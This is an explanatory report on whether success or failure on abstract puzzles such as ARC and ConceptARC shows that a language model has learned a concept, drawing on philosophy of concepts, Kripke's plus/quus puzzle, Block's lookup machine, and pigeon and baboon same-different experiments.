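# Can tests on abstract tasks show that a language model has learned an abstract concept?

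## The question and the inference behind it

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Most current ones are then trained to answer questions and reason step by step. To find out what a model has learned, researchers often give it abstract tasks, which are puzzles with unfamiliar material, meant to be solved by applying a general concept such as "inside", "same" or "sorted order". Language models now do well on many of these tasks. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a good score shows that the model has the concept, and about what a bad score shows.

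*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a typical puzzle. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids. The left-hand grid of each pair holds several objects, meaning connected patches of colour on a black background, and the right-hand grid shows the same scene after some change. In one pair, the left-hand grid might contain, from top to bottom, a red bar, a blue square, a green L-shape and a yellow bar, while the right-hand grid contains only the square and the L, in the same positions. Another pair has other shapes in other colours, perhaps five of them, and again the highest and the lowest are missing from the right-hand grid. The solver is then given a new left-hand grid and has to draw the right-hand one.

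The intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects and leave everything else unchanged, but the words "top" and "bottom" don't appear in the grids. To find the rule in the intended way, a solver has to see patches of colour as objects, order them by vertical position and pick the highest and lowest, whatever the objects' size, shape, colour or number.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the format in a collection called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle has about three worked pairs on average. Grids range from a single cell to thirty by thirty and use up to ten colours. The solver must build the whole answer grid, including choosing its height and width, and gets credit only if every cell is right in one of three attempts. Chollet tried to limit the knowledge a solver needs to knowledge close to what people are born with, such as a grasp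 of objects, small numbers and simple geometry. People see the grids as pictures, while models usually receive them as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour.

The top-and-bottom puzzle comes from ConceptARC, a later collection organised around sixteen concepts, with ten puzzles for each concept and three test grids for each puzzle (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023, *The ConceptARC Benchmark*). ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now includes ARC-AGI-3, a later version of ARC that replaces the still grids with interactive environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

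### Three senses of "abstract concept"

Psychologists use the phrase "abstract concept" in more than one way. In the most familiar use, a concept is abstract when it refers to nothing we can perceive. *Grounded understanding of abstract concepts* gives peace and justice as examples, since neither calls up the kind of mental picture that a word for a visible object does. This definition is limited because, as *Is justice grounded?* points out, it describes these concepts only by what they lack. Being abstract in this sense is different from abstraction, the process of generalising over instances. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (2025) notes that concrete concepts also involve abstraction. For example, anyone who has learned "flower" has generalised over many visible flowers.

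Relations between things are abstract in a different way. "Same", "different", "inside" and "above" can describe visible objects, and *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership* (2025) counts these concepts as abstract even when the features compared are size, colour or shape. Similarly, in research on animals, *Same/Different Abstract Concept Learning by Archerfish (Toxotes chatareus)* contrasts natural categories, whose members share some feature, with abstract concepts, which rest on relationships and so are not tied to particular stimuli. A fish that has learned to respond to one pair of matching shapes may have learned only about those shapes, but if it responds the same way to new matching pairs, "same" better describes what it has learned.

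An abstract concept can also be a rule with open places, such as addition. Addition has two places that any numbers can fill, and it gives one result for each pair. Nobody could learn it by memorizing every sum, because there are infinitely many. *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler rule of this kind from infant research. The sequences "ga ti ti" and "wo fe fe" have no sounds in common, but both fit the pattern ABB, where A and B can be any syllables.

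Most tests on abstract tasks concern relations and rules, rather than concepts like justice, which would be hard to represent in a coloured grid and even harder to mark. ConceptARC's groups include "Inside and Outside" and "Same and Different", which are relations, and "Copy" and "Count", which work more like rules because they can apply to any object. The top-and-bottom puzzle needs both the relation "higher than" and a rule that deletes whatever is at either end. In this report, "abstract concept" therefore means a relation, category or rule that applies across cases with different surface features.

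A concept in this sense differs from a fact. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines concepts as elements of thought that a thinker can recombine. The thought that birds fly combines the concepts of birds and flying, and each can appear in other thoughts. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is information stored with the concept of Paris. Someone who answers "Paris" from memory still knows the fact, but someone who answers the top-and-bottom puzzle by remembering its solution has given no evidence about whether they can pick out the top and bottom of anything else.

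### Performance and competence

A student who cheats in an exam can get full marks without knowing the subject, and a student who knows it well can panic and fail. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses these examples to introduce a distinction that cognitive science took from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Performance is what someone does on a test, and competence is the underlying ability that the test is supposed to measure.

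Talk of what a student knows may seem out of place for a machine, so Millière and Rathkopf also define performance and competence without it. Performance, in an experiment, is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. This definition of competence depends on which conditions count as ideal, and people can disagree about that. It seems fair to give a nervous student a quiet room, but not the answer sheet. For a language model, the equivalent choices include the wording of the question, the format of the answer and the amount of step-by-step reasoning allowed.

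Both kinds of mismatch can occur with models, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that a single test, passed or failed, does not settle whether a model has a capacity. That is correct, but it doesn't explain when a result is good evidence about a capacity. To answer that, it helps to write out the reasoning that leads from a test score to the claim that a model has learned a concept.

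### The inference from success

Let T be a set of tasks and C the concept they are built to need. The argument for crediting a model with the concept then runs:

1. The model solves T.
2. Nothing without C would solve T.
3. So the model has C.

People seldom state the argument in this form, but it is common in practice. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a model that scores well on mathematics problems is said to have mathematical reasoning. The reception of OpenAI's o3 was similar. Beger and colleagues report that a pre-release version, at its high-effort setting, solved 88% of a set of ARC puzzles, while people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. They also report that Chollet called the result a qualitative shift in what AI could do.

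The argument is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Anyone can check the first premise by marking the answers. The second premise is a claim about every possible way of solving T, so a single counterexample refutes it.

When Beger and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to state the rule for the top-and-bottom puzzle, it described a procedure that ranks the shapes by size, breaks ties by the colour's code number, and deletes the first two. This rule fits all the worked pairs even though it ignores the shapes' vertical position. It gave a wrong answer on the test grid, but would have given the right one if the first two shapes in the ranking had also been the top and bottom ones.

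One response is to enlarge T. Moskvichev and colleagues accept that solving a single counting puzzle does not show a grasp of counting, since the solver may have used some other strategy. They wrote many variations on each concept so that a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers without the concept, would be very unlikely to work on most of the puzzles in a group. They still found a few shortcuts. In some puzzles, for example, the right answer is simply a copy of the test grid. The second premise is much more believable for a varied group than for one puzzle. But it is also a weaker claim, because "very unlikely" has replaced "nothing", so the conclusion weakens to "the model probably has C".

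Infant researchers have defended the same premise in the same way. Visser and colleagues describe the original experiments from 1999, in which seven-month-olds heard two minutes of syllables in an ABA or ABB pattern, then new syllables that kept or broke the pattern. Fifteen of the sixteen infants listened longer when the pattern broke. But ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not, so an infant could have told them apart by the repetition alone. The experimenters therefore ran another version with AAB and ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition, and all sixteen infants listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern. This removed one shortcut, but an infant might still have gone by whether the repetition came early or late.

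*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that very different systems can produce the same outputs, so outputs alone are not enough to attribute a competence to a system. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) apply this point to text, where familiar word patterns and a grasp of meaning can lead to the same plausible sentence. They think that language models do form abstractions, but ordinary benchmark scores could not settle the question, so they designed tasks on which word patterns and meaning would lead to different answers.

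The second premise is also more believable for some test-takers than for others. Chollet's example is chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and we can safely infer that ability from their play. A chess program can play just as well without general intelligence, because its skill may have come from its programmers.

Some researchers would drop the inference altogether. Yanai Elazar, who works on language models at the Allen Institute for AI, told Ananya in *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* that a good score on a dataset shows only good performance on that dataset. This seems right as a warning about particular benchmarks, but it is too strong as a general rule, since a school exam is also a finite set of questions and we do learn something from the marks. It is more useful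 to ask, for each test, for evidence that solvers without the concept would fail it.

### The inference from failure

The argument for denying a model the concept runs in parallel:

1. The model fails T.
2. Anything with C would solve T.
3. So the model lacks C.

This argument is also valid, and the dispute is again over its second premise. The premise about success was that solving the tasks requires the concept, while this one is that having the concept is enough to solve them. A test can satisfy either premise without the other. If a puzzle requires both the concept "inside" and a great deal of patience, solving it may be good evidence for the concept, but failing it may show only a lack of patience. With a very easy puzzle, failure tends to be good evidence that the concept is missing, while success could have many other explanations.

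*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) considers a model that passes some tasks and fails others, when we would expect a model with a general capacity to pass them all. It concludes that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule the capacity out. ARC's all-or-nothing scoring illustrates this, because a solver that removes exactly the right two objects but draws the grid one row too short gets the same zero as a solver that understood nothing about the puzzle. Moskvichev and colleagues found such "near misses" among people. On a puzzle about copying, one participant correctly copied an object into a rectangle but then wrongly deleted the original. It is hard to believe that this person lacked the concept of copying.

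Repeated failure is stronger evidence that an ability is missing, but the same problem remains. Visser and colleagues repeated the syllable experiment with 650 infants in 30 laboratories and found no difference in looking time between patterns that fitted the rule and patterns that broke it. The data favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by a factor of about thirty. Concluding that infants cannot learn such rules still requires assuming that infants who had learned the rule would have shown a difference in looking time. The researchers considered how their syllables differed from the original ones and judged that these differences were unlikely to explain the result on their own. They could not exclude some unidentified feature of the design, and related projects are trying other measures, such as pupil size. They conclude that, at a minimum, infants' ability to show rule learning depends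 on context. The result is strong evidence against a robust effect, but weaker evidence against the ability itself.

### The symmetry problem

Both inferences also apply to people. On ConceptARC's 480 test grids, people got 73% right at the first attempt, but nobody has concluded from their errors that adults lack concepts such as "inside" or "same". Moskvichev and colleagues included some very easy puzzles as attention checks and removed participants who failed two or more of them. That was sensible with paid volunteers who could finish sooner by pretending to be stuck, but it means that the experimenters attributed a person's failure on the simplest puzzles to inattention, whereas the same failure by a model could be taken as evidence of a missing concept. We also rarely ask how a person arrived at a right answer before crediting them with the concept behind it. Millière and Rathkopf observe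 that psychologists who study people use the distinction between performance and competence to excuse failures as well as to discount successes, whereas researchers who study language models use it almost exclusively to discount successes. They regard this asymmetry as a sign of bias unless someone can justify it. Chollet's remark about chess suggests one possible justification, since we know much more about how people acquire their skills than about how a given model does. Holding models to a stricter standard requires an argument of that kind, while using the same standard for both requires explaining why the difference in how they acquire skills does not matter.

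## What counts as having an abstract concept

Whether people and models should meet the same standard depends partly on what the standard is for. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, treat it as fairly uncontroversial that we need concepts to categorise, infer, remember, learn and make decisions. There is much less agreement about what it takes to have a concept. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), psychologists tend to use "concept" for internal representations such as images, logicians use it for sets of objects and functions defined over them, and philosophers of mind have proposed, among other things, rules of inference and abilities to discriminate. These views lead to different tests, and a system can pass one while failing another.

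### Five criteria

The simplest criterion is the ability to sort examples, so someone has the concept "same" if they can separate matching pairs from non-matching ones. This criterion suits animals and infants, who can't explain themselves, and researchers used it to test the archerfish. But sorting also depends on perception. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) point out in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* that a person who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat. Two different concepts can also sort the same items identically. Suppose the task is to say whether a blue shape is inside a red one. A blue shape inside a red one must be smaller than it, so if every blue shape outside is larger, "smaller" gives the same answers as "inside".

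A more demanding criterion is being able to state a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* traces this idea to Socrates, who wanted to know what all pious things have in common and tested each proposed answer by looking for counterexamples. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an everyday example, in which we trust that someone who can accurately define a haiku understands what one is. The criterion is too strict for a concept like "same", which most adults use all day but would struggle to define without a synonym. It can also be too lenient, because someone may be able to state a rule without being able to apply it.

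*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) tested separately whether a model could write a formula and whether it could use it. The study paired each of 214 school arithmetic problems with a second problem that had the same structure but a new story and new numbers. A model first had to write a general formula for the original problem, such as (a − b − c) × d, and then apply its own formula to the new numbers. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 problems. It then solved 181 of the 191 paired problems with ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the numbers came from a wider range. Some of those failures may be multiplication slips, which would be weak evidence about the model's grasp of the formula. Even so, writing a correct formula was a poor predictor of whether the model could use it.

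Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, propose that understanding a concept requires being able to use it in varied contexts. Their example is "barrier", which covers fences, high prices, entrance exams and import tariffs. They applied this criterion to two neural networks, MRNet and SCL, that did well on RAVEN, a set of problems modelled on a common type of IQ test. Each problem is a three-by-three table of shapes with the last cell missing, and the solver picks the answer from eight candidates. After training on 30,000 problems, MRNet solved 73% of another 10,000 and SCL solved 89%.

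Odouard and Mitchell then wrote 210 new problems about sameness and 80 about progression, meaning a steady increase or decrease along each row. The training problems had included both ideas. MRNet's accuracy fell to 49% on sameness and 44% on progression, and SCL's fell to 62% and 68%. Guessing would give 12.5%, so both networks had learned something that carried over to the new problems, but much less than their original scores suggested. Odouard and Mitchell also ran a smaller trial with a program that had come second in a public ARC competition. The program had solved one puzzle about top and bottom and one about boundaries, but it solved only 4 of 14 new puzzles about top and bottom and 1 of 12 about boundaries. They offer this result only as an illustration because there were so few puzzles.

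The varied-contexts criterion is hard to apply when a context requires knowledge beyond the concept being tested. A child who understands fences but has never heard of import taxes will not see that a tariff is a barrier, because the child lacks the concept "tariff" rather than "barrier". Odouard and Mitchell tried to avoid this problem by writing variations they believed people would find easy, though they had not yet tested them on people. It is also not obvious how varied the contexts need to be.

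Another criterion is whether someone makes the right inferences. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which a sign means "and" because of the part it plays in reasoning. Someone who has the concept will infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet". Prosser (2001) contrasts such views, called inferential role semantics, with conceptual atomism, which he defends. According to conceptual atomism, a concept's identity does not depend on the thinker's other concepts. The inferential account works well for "and" but less well for spatial relations. If the cup is inside the box and the box is inside the van, then the cup is inside the van. But the same pattern holds for "below" and "smaller than", so a system could get every inference of this form right without being able to tell "inside" from "below". It is also hard to say which inferences a person must make to have a concept.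 Someone who thinks that whales are fish draws some wrong conclusions about whales, but seems to need the concept of a whale to be wrong about them.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected the inferential approach. McGinn reports in *Fodor on Concept Possession* that Fodor held that to have the concept of a prime number is simply to be able to think about prime numbers as such. McGinn disagrees, arguing that concepts are more basic than any ability. Even if Fodor is right, his account is little help to someone designing a test, because the test is meant to find out whether a system can think about primes "as such".

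The last criterion is the ability to combine the concept freely with others. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, under which anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, and that *b* is F. A person who can think that the cup is inside the box, but can't think that the box is inside the van, or that the cup is above the box, may have learned only a fixed phrase. The constraint is hard to accept without limits, since it isn't clear that anyone can think that Tuesday is inside the number seven. *The Generality of Particular Thought* restricts it to a reasonable range of objects and properties, and even then argues against a strong version and for a weaker one.

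Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a related property of language understanding, systematicity, in 1988. Anyone who can understand "the cat is on the mat" can also understand "the mat is on the cat", and they took this to show that the two sentences are made of the same parts. The obvious test for systematicity is to train a model on blue squares and red circles and see whether it recognises a blue circle. Pavlick, in *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, argues that success on such a test is neither necessary nor sufficient for having concepts with reusable parts. A model may pass because its training data included blue circles, and nobody can check the data of today's models exhaustively. A network that represents pictures as points in a space may also pass by placing the blue circle somewhere between the two examples it knows, without composing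 it from their parts. And a system that does combine colour with shape can still fail because it processes images poorly, or because red circles were so common in training that it guesses "circle" for anything red.

### A specification that a network can pass or fail

Pavlick's objections apply to tests that measure only behaviour. She and Charles Lovering made a more detailed proposal, in which having a concept is something like meeting a software specification. They place the question at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what a system does and why, but not how it does it. If the question also covered how, the answer might depend on whether the system stores explicit symbols or lists of numbers, and neural networks would fail by definition. Even Fodor and Pylyshyn, severe critics of neural networks, accepted that a network could implement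 a system of symbols, though they did not explain how anyone would recognise a network that had done so.

The specification draws on five conditions from Fodor's book *Concepts*. Fodor required that concepts act as causes and effects in the mind, that they apply to things in the world, that they are parts of thoughts and of one another, that people learn many of them, and that different people can share them. Lovering and Pavlick left out learning, which they thought nobody would dispute for neural networks, and turned the rest into four tests:

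1. **Grounded.** The system gives things the labels that an ideal human observer would give them, and changes its label when the relevant feature changes.
2. **Type.** A single detector for a concept, such as "vertical", works on the system's internal representations whatever else is in the picture.
3. **Modular.** Deleting one concept from the internal representation leaves the others in place.
4. **Causal.** Deleting a concept changes the system's answers wherever they should depend on that concept, and nowhere else.

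Three of these tests involve the system's internal state, but they still fit a question about what a system does because they concern what each internal part does. A very different machine would also pass if its parts did the same things.

Lovering and Pavlick generated pictures of eighteen made-up classes with names like "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of outline. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They tested five image-recognition networks, three already trained by other researchers on large collections of pictures and two with no prior training. None was a language model of the kind that solves ARC puzzles.

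The networks labelled about 98% of the pictures correctly. In another test, 99% of the training examples in each class shared a colour, so the networks could learn to use colour instead of shape. The three pretrained networks still labelled about 75% of pictures correctly when colour did not indicate the class, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Detectors for "vertical" and the other simple concepts worked well on classes they had not been trained on, especially when they had been trained on many others. Deleting one concept mostly left the others detectable.

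All five networks failed the causal test. After Lovering and Pavlick deleted the information about layout, for example, the networks could still tell apart classes that differed only in layout. A detector could find the simple concepts in the networks, but there was no evidence that the networks used them to choose a label. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might represent "dax" as a separate unit from "oval" and "horizontal", and use only that unit. The deletion may also have been incomplete, because their method removed only information that a simple linear classifier could detect. They also looked for signs that the networks built the classes out of the simple concepts from one layer to the next. Overall error rates fitted that idea, but on individual pictures the errors mostly did not match until the final layer, and Lovering and Pavlick regard the result as inconclusive.

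They also consider passing their tests necessary but not sufficient for having a concept. A "dax" is an unordered list of features, so the tests leave out concepts like "on", where swapping the nouns in "the cat is on the mat" changes the meaning. This is a large omission because many abstract concepts are relations.

People also did the labelling task. In 1,500 answers from 150 participants, each shown three examples of every class, the majority label was correct 63% of the time. Lovering and Pavlick didn't conclude that people lack the concepts, because the mistakes were predictable and often came from edges that were hard to see as fuzzy or clean. This is a reasonable use of the distinction between performance and competence. It relies on the pattern of errors, which can also be examined in a model.

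### Plus and quus

All five criteria, and the four tests, rely on a finite number of observations. An abstract rule covers infinitely many cases. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke turned this gap into a puzzle, which he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* presents it, I have never added numbers larger than 57, and I now work out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" I had always meant a different function, called quus:

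- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

If I meant quus, I should have answered 5. Every sum I have done fits quus as well as addition, so my past answers can't show which one I meant. The number 57 is just a convenient example. Nobody lives long enough to add every number, so there is always a largest number that a person has dealt with, and a version of quus that differs from addition just beyond it.

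Sanson, in *Meaning and Rule-Following*, lists an objection to the natural reply that I was always disposed to answer 125, which is that a person's dispositions are finite too, and so also fit some function like quus. According to Barman and colleagues, Kripke's own solution was that an answer counts as correct because it survives correction by a community. They think this helps speakers more than models, since a speaker takes part in a continuing practice, while a model in a test only answers a fixed set of marked questions. This difference seems to come from benchmarks more than from models, because a tester can also correct a model and see what it does next. Barman and colleagues also note that a community's practice determines which answer is right but doesn't explain what ability produced it.

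Kripke asked what makes it true that someone means addition. People who test models usually ask the more modest question of which function the model computes, and they can use ordinary scientific reasoning to investigate it. A rule that works on familiar lengths and fails on longer ones is a much less bizarre hypothesis about a neural network than quus is about a schoolteacher.

Barman and colleagues found networks that behave this way. They trained Lucie-7B, a fairly small language model, on sums of numbers with up to thirty digits. It got 98.6% of new sums in that range right, but only 13.6% with numbers of thirty-one or thirty-two digits and 2.3% with thirty-three or thirty-four. Independent errors at a constant rate per digit can't explain this drop, because the rate implied by 98.6% would leave accuracy above 95% at thirty-two digits. A person adding on paper would also make more mistakes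 as the numbers grew, but would be unlikely to start getting most sums wrong at thirty-one digits.

The result doesn't show that networks in general can't extend addition to longer numbers. When Barman and colleagues gave another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, an explicit marker for each digit's column, its accuracy on numbers three or four digits beyond its training range rose from zero to 34%. They also acknowledge that longer sums test the ability to represent long numerals as well as the ability to add them. A model that has the rule for addition could therefore still fail because it loses track of the digits.

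In another experiment, the models had to follow a step-by-step procedure for adding two numbers and write down every step. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of those. It may well have used another sound method for the other 66. Those 66 answers are evidence that the model did not carry out the procedure it was given, but much weaker evidence about whether it can add.

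### Right answers from storage

Ned Block described another way to get right answers without the ability they seem to show. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagines a team of programmers who write out every sensible conversation that a person could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because a person can type only so much in that time. A very simple machine uses the list to reply. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

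The machine would give a sensible answer to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We would admire his play until we learned how he did it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. He rules out only certain processes, including the machine's, and would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

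*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. Block considers the objection that the machine can handle only conversations up to a fixed length, and answers that people also have a limit because they die.

Block also considers the objection that the machine is physically impossible. By a rough estimate, its list would need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. Someone testing an actual model doesn't have to allow for every logically possible machine. Real models have limited storage and training data, so a tester can sometimes show, by counting the answers needed, that a model could not have stored them all.

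### What a hundred right answers rule out

There are 900 three-digit numbers, so there are 810,000 ordered pairs of them. A table of all their sums would fit in less than two megabytes. A model that adds every pair correctly could, in principle, have memorized the whole table.

A model that gets a hundred random ten-digit sums right has not simply memorized the answers. There are nine billion ten-digit numbers, and so about 8.1 × 10^19 ordered pairs of them. Even if a training set held a hundred trillion words and every word were a different ten-digit sum with its answer, it would cover only about one pair in 810,000. The chance that any of the hundred test sums had appeared in it would be about one in 8,100.

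A language model that hasn't looked up a whole answer may still have looked up parts of it. A child who adds on paper uses a memorised table of 100 single-digit sums and a procedure for carrying. We would still say that the child has the concept of addition, because the small table and the general procedure together cover an unlimited number of cases, whereas Block's machine needs a new entry for every case.

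Many wrong procedures would also give correct answers to the hundred sums. One is a version of quus that adds numbers of up to ten digits correctly and answers 5 for anything longer. No quantity of random ten-digit sums can expose it, because it gives the same answers as addition on all of them. The tester has to try longer numbers, and even then can't rule out a similar rule that fails at a still greater length.

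Even a model that answers a hundred ten-digit sums correctly may get others wrong. If its true error rate is *p*, and the test items are independent random draws, the chance of getting all hundred right is (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.03, so the upper 95% confidence bound on the error rate is about 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 right answers in a row.

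The bound is an average over sums of that kind, so it may hide a complete failure on a rare type. For example, a procedure might fail whenever a carry must pass through four or more columns in a row, as it does in 1,000,099,995 + 1,000,000,005. This requires one column's digits to add up to at least ten and the digits in each of the next four columns to add up to exactly nine, which happens in only about one random ten-digit sum in 3,700. A model with this fault would answer a hundred random sums correctly about 97% of the time. A tester who thought of long carries in advance could expose the fault with one such sum.

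### Behaviour alone, or something more

Some people would say that a model has an abstract concept if it passes well-chosen tests of every kind. Sean Trott, in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, calls this the "duck test" view, on which a model understands if it behaves as though it does. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett as holding a similar view. Dummett thought that if a robot behaved in the ways essential to a speaker, we would have as much right to credit it with implicit knowledge of the language as we have with a person, even if its mechanism were entirely different.

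Trott calls the opposing view "axiomatic rejection". On this view, language models lack something that understanding requires, so no behaviour could show that they understand. The proposed requirement is often contact with the world, as in Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument about systems trained only on text. Other proposed requirements are the ability to take expressions apart and recombine them, and an internal model of the situation a text describes.

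Trott thinks both views have awkward consequences. Someone who decides in advance that models can't understand has to treat every test a model passes as a bad test, including tests we accept for people. Someone who relies on the duck test has to say how many tests are enough and what score counts as a pass, and the answers tend to look arbitrary. He describes himself as "more of a duck tester at heart", but he wants each side to commit to what would count as evidence.

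Those who rely on behaviour could make such a commitment fairly concrete. Before testing a model on "inside", they could list the kinds of material the model should handle, include cases where likely substitutes such as "smaller" give a different answer, and decide what score would count as evidence against the model having the concept. A sudden collapse in performance just outside the training range, like Lucie-7B's, should then count as evidence that the model had learned something narrower.

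Those who require something more may also be able to say in advance what evidence would satisfy them, depending on what they require. Trott points out that people who require an internal model of the situation can look for one, and a network could in principle have one. People who share Block's concern with process could accept results like those of the causal test if a future network passed it. Contact with the world is harder to test for, because it may be a fact about how a system was built. Two models might behave identically even though only one had ever received pictures. In that case the relevant evidence is the system's history, and the people who set the condition need to say what kind of contact would meet it. Trott's complaint about John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a system that follows rules for manipulating symbols, is that it is never clear what would satisfy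 Searle.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained to predict language form representations that share important features with human concepts, and suggests that meaning can arise from the relations among concepts. This should carry some weight with anyone who thinks contact with the world matters because of what it allows a system to learn, but it would not persuade someone who thinks such contact is required by definition. Contact with the world also seems a more natural requirement for some concepts than for others. A full grasp of "inside" plausibly involves knowing something about containers, but it is much less clear what a model would have to touch or see to grasp addition.

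### Is it all or nothing?

Trott suggests that a model might have some aspects of understanding without others. The five criteria support this, at least as a description of the evidence, because a system can sort well but define badly, or state a formula but misapply it. A partial score on a single criterion is harder to interpret. SCL's 62% on sameness might mean that it had the concept but applied it unreliably, or that it had a narrower concept and applied it well. In the four examples that Odouard and Mitchell print, SCL was right when everything in a row stayed the same and when only the colour did. It was wrong when number and shape stayed the same while other things varied, and when each outer shape matched the shape inside it. Errors that cluster in this way suggest a narrower concept, since unreliability would scatter them over every kind of problem, but four examples are too few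 to settle the question.

We readily describe children this way. A six-year-old who can add numbers up to twenty has learned some addition, and a teacher would want to know where the ability stops. Similarly, finding that a model applies "same" to colours but not to the relation between an inner and an outer shape is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. There may still be a minimum for having a concept, so even a weak form of Evans's constraint matters. If a system could apply "inside" only to one particular cup and one particular box, it would be odd to say that it had a small amount of the concept.

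## Right answers from the wrong rule

Animal psychologists met this problem well before anyone gave language models puzzles. In the 1990s, several pigeons learned to report whether the items in a picture were all the same or all different, even when they had never seen the items before. Success on new material is the usual evidence for an abstract concept. But further tests suggested that the birds were responding to how varied the picture was, which normally goes along with whether its items are different.

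### Pigeons, baboons and variety

Young and Wasserman's *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination* describes the basic experiment, in which four pigeons learned to tell "same" pictures from "different" ones. Each picture held sixteen small computer icons scattered over a five-by-five grid. A "same" picture repeated one icon sixteen times, and a "different" picture showed sixteen different icons. The pigeons got food for pecking a green button after a "same" picture and a red button after a "different" one, with the colours reversed for half the birds. After 4,800 trials, they were right 93% of the time. With new icons they were right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

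A bird that had learned only about particular icons would have failed with new ones. But a bird that went by variety would also pass, because sixteen different icons are more varied than sixteen copies of one icon, whichever icons are used. To test whether the pigeons were going by variety or by an "all the same or not" rule, Young and Wasserman showed them mixtures, such as four different icons and twelve identical ones. Under the rule, every mixture belongs with the "different" pictures, but the pigeons pecked "different" more often as the variety increased. In one experiment, every mixture had four kinds of icon, and only the number of copies of each changed, from thirteen of one and one of each of the others to four of each. The pigeons still responded to the change, so they weren't just going by the number of kinds.

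*An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination* measures variety by entropy. If p₁ is the share of the icons that are of the first kind, p₂ the share of the second kind, and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

For sixteen identical icons, the only share is 1, so H = 0. For sixteen different icons, each share is 1/16, whose logarithm is −4, so H = 4. Across three experiments, entropy accounted for 85% of the variance in the pigeons' responses to different types of mixture, compared with 70% for the number of kinds of icon.

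The entropy account also predicts that a pigeon trained on sixteen icons will call two different icons "same", even though they are about the simplest example of difference. Two different icons have an entropy of only 1, which is closer to the 0 of identical icons than to the 4 of sixteen different ones. When the experimenters reduced the number of icons, the pigeons still classified "same" pictures correctly, but they called more and more of the "different" pictures "same", and did so consistently when there were only two icons.

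The evidence from baboons is a little weaker. *Effects of number of items on the baboon's discrimination* (Wasserman, Young and Fagot, 2001) tested them with between 2 and 24 icons. With two or four icons, the baboons responded indiscriminately and mostly favoured one position on the screen. That fits the entropy account, but animals confused by an unfamiliar display might do the same, whereas the pigeons made a specific error the account had predicted. Mixtures gave better evidence. In Wasserman, Fagot and Young's *Same-Different Conceptualization by Baboons (Papio papio)*, entropy described the baboons' responses better than several rival measures did. Shifting and blurring the icons also gave no sign that the baboons relied on how orderly the picture looked.

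Other researchers disputed the account. Blaisdell and Cook (2005) showed six pigeons two pairs of coloured shapes, for example two red circles on one side and a yellow square and a blue chevron on the other. Three birds had to peck the matching pair and three the non-matching pair. There were 32,400 possible displays, and once trained, the birds could also do the task with new colours, shapes and sizes. So pigeons can tell same from different with only two items. But they may still have been using variety, because judging a pair by its variety always gives the same answer as judging whether its items match. A matching pair has entropy 0 and a non-matching pair has entropy 1, and a bird trained on pairs from the start may just learn to tell 0 from 1.

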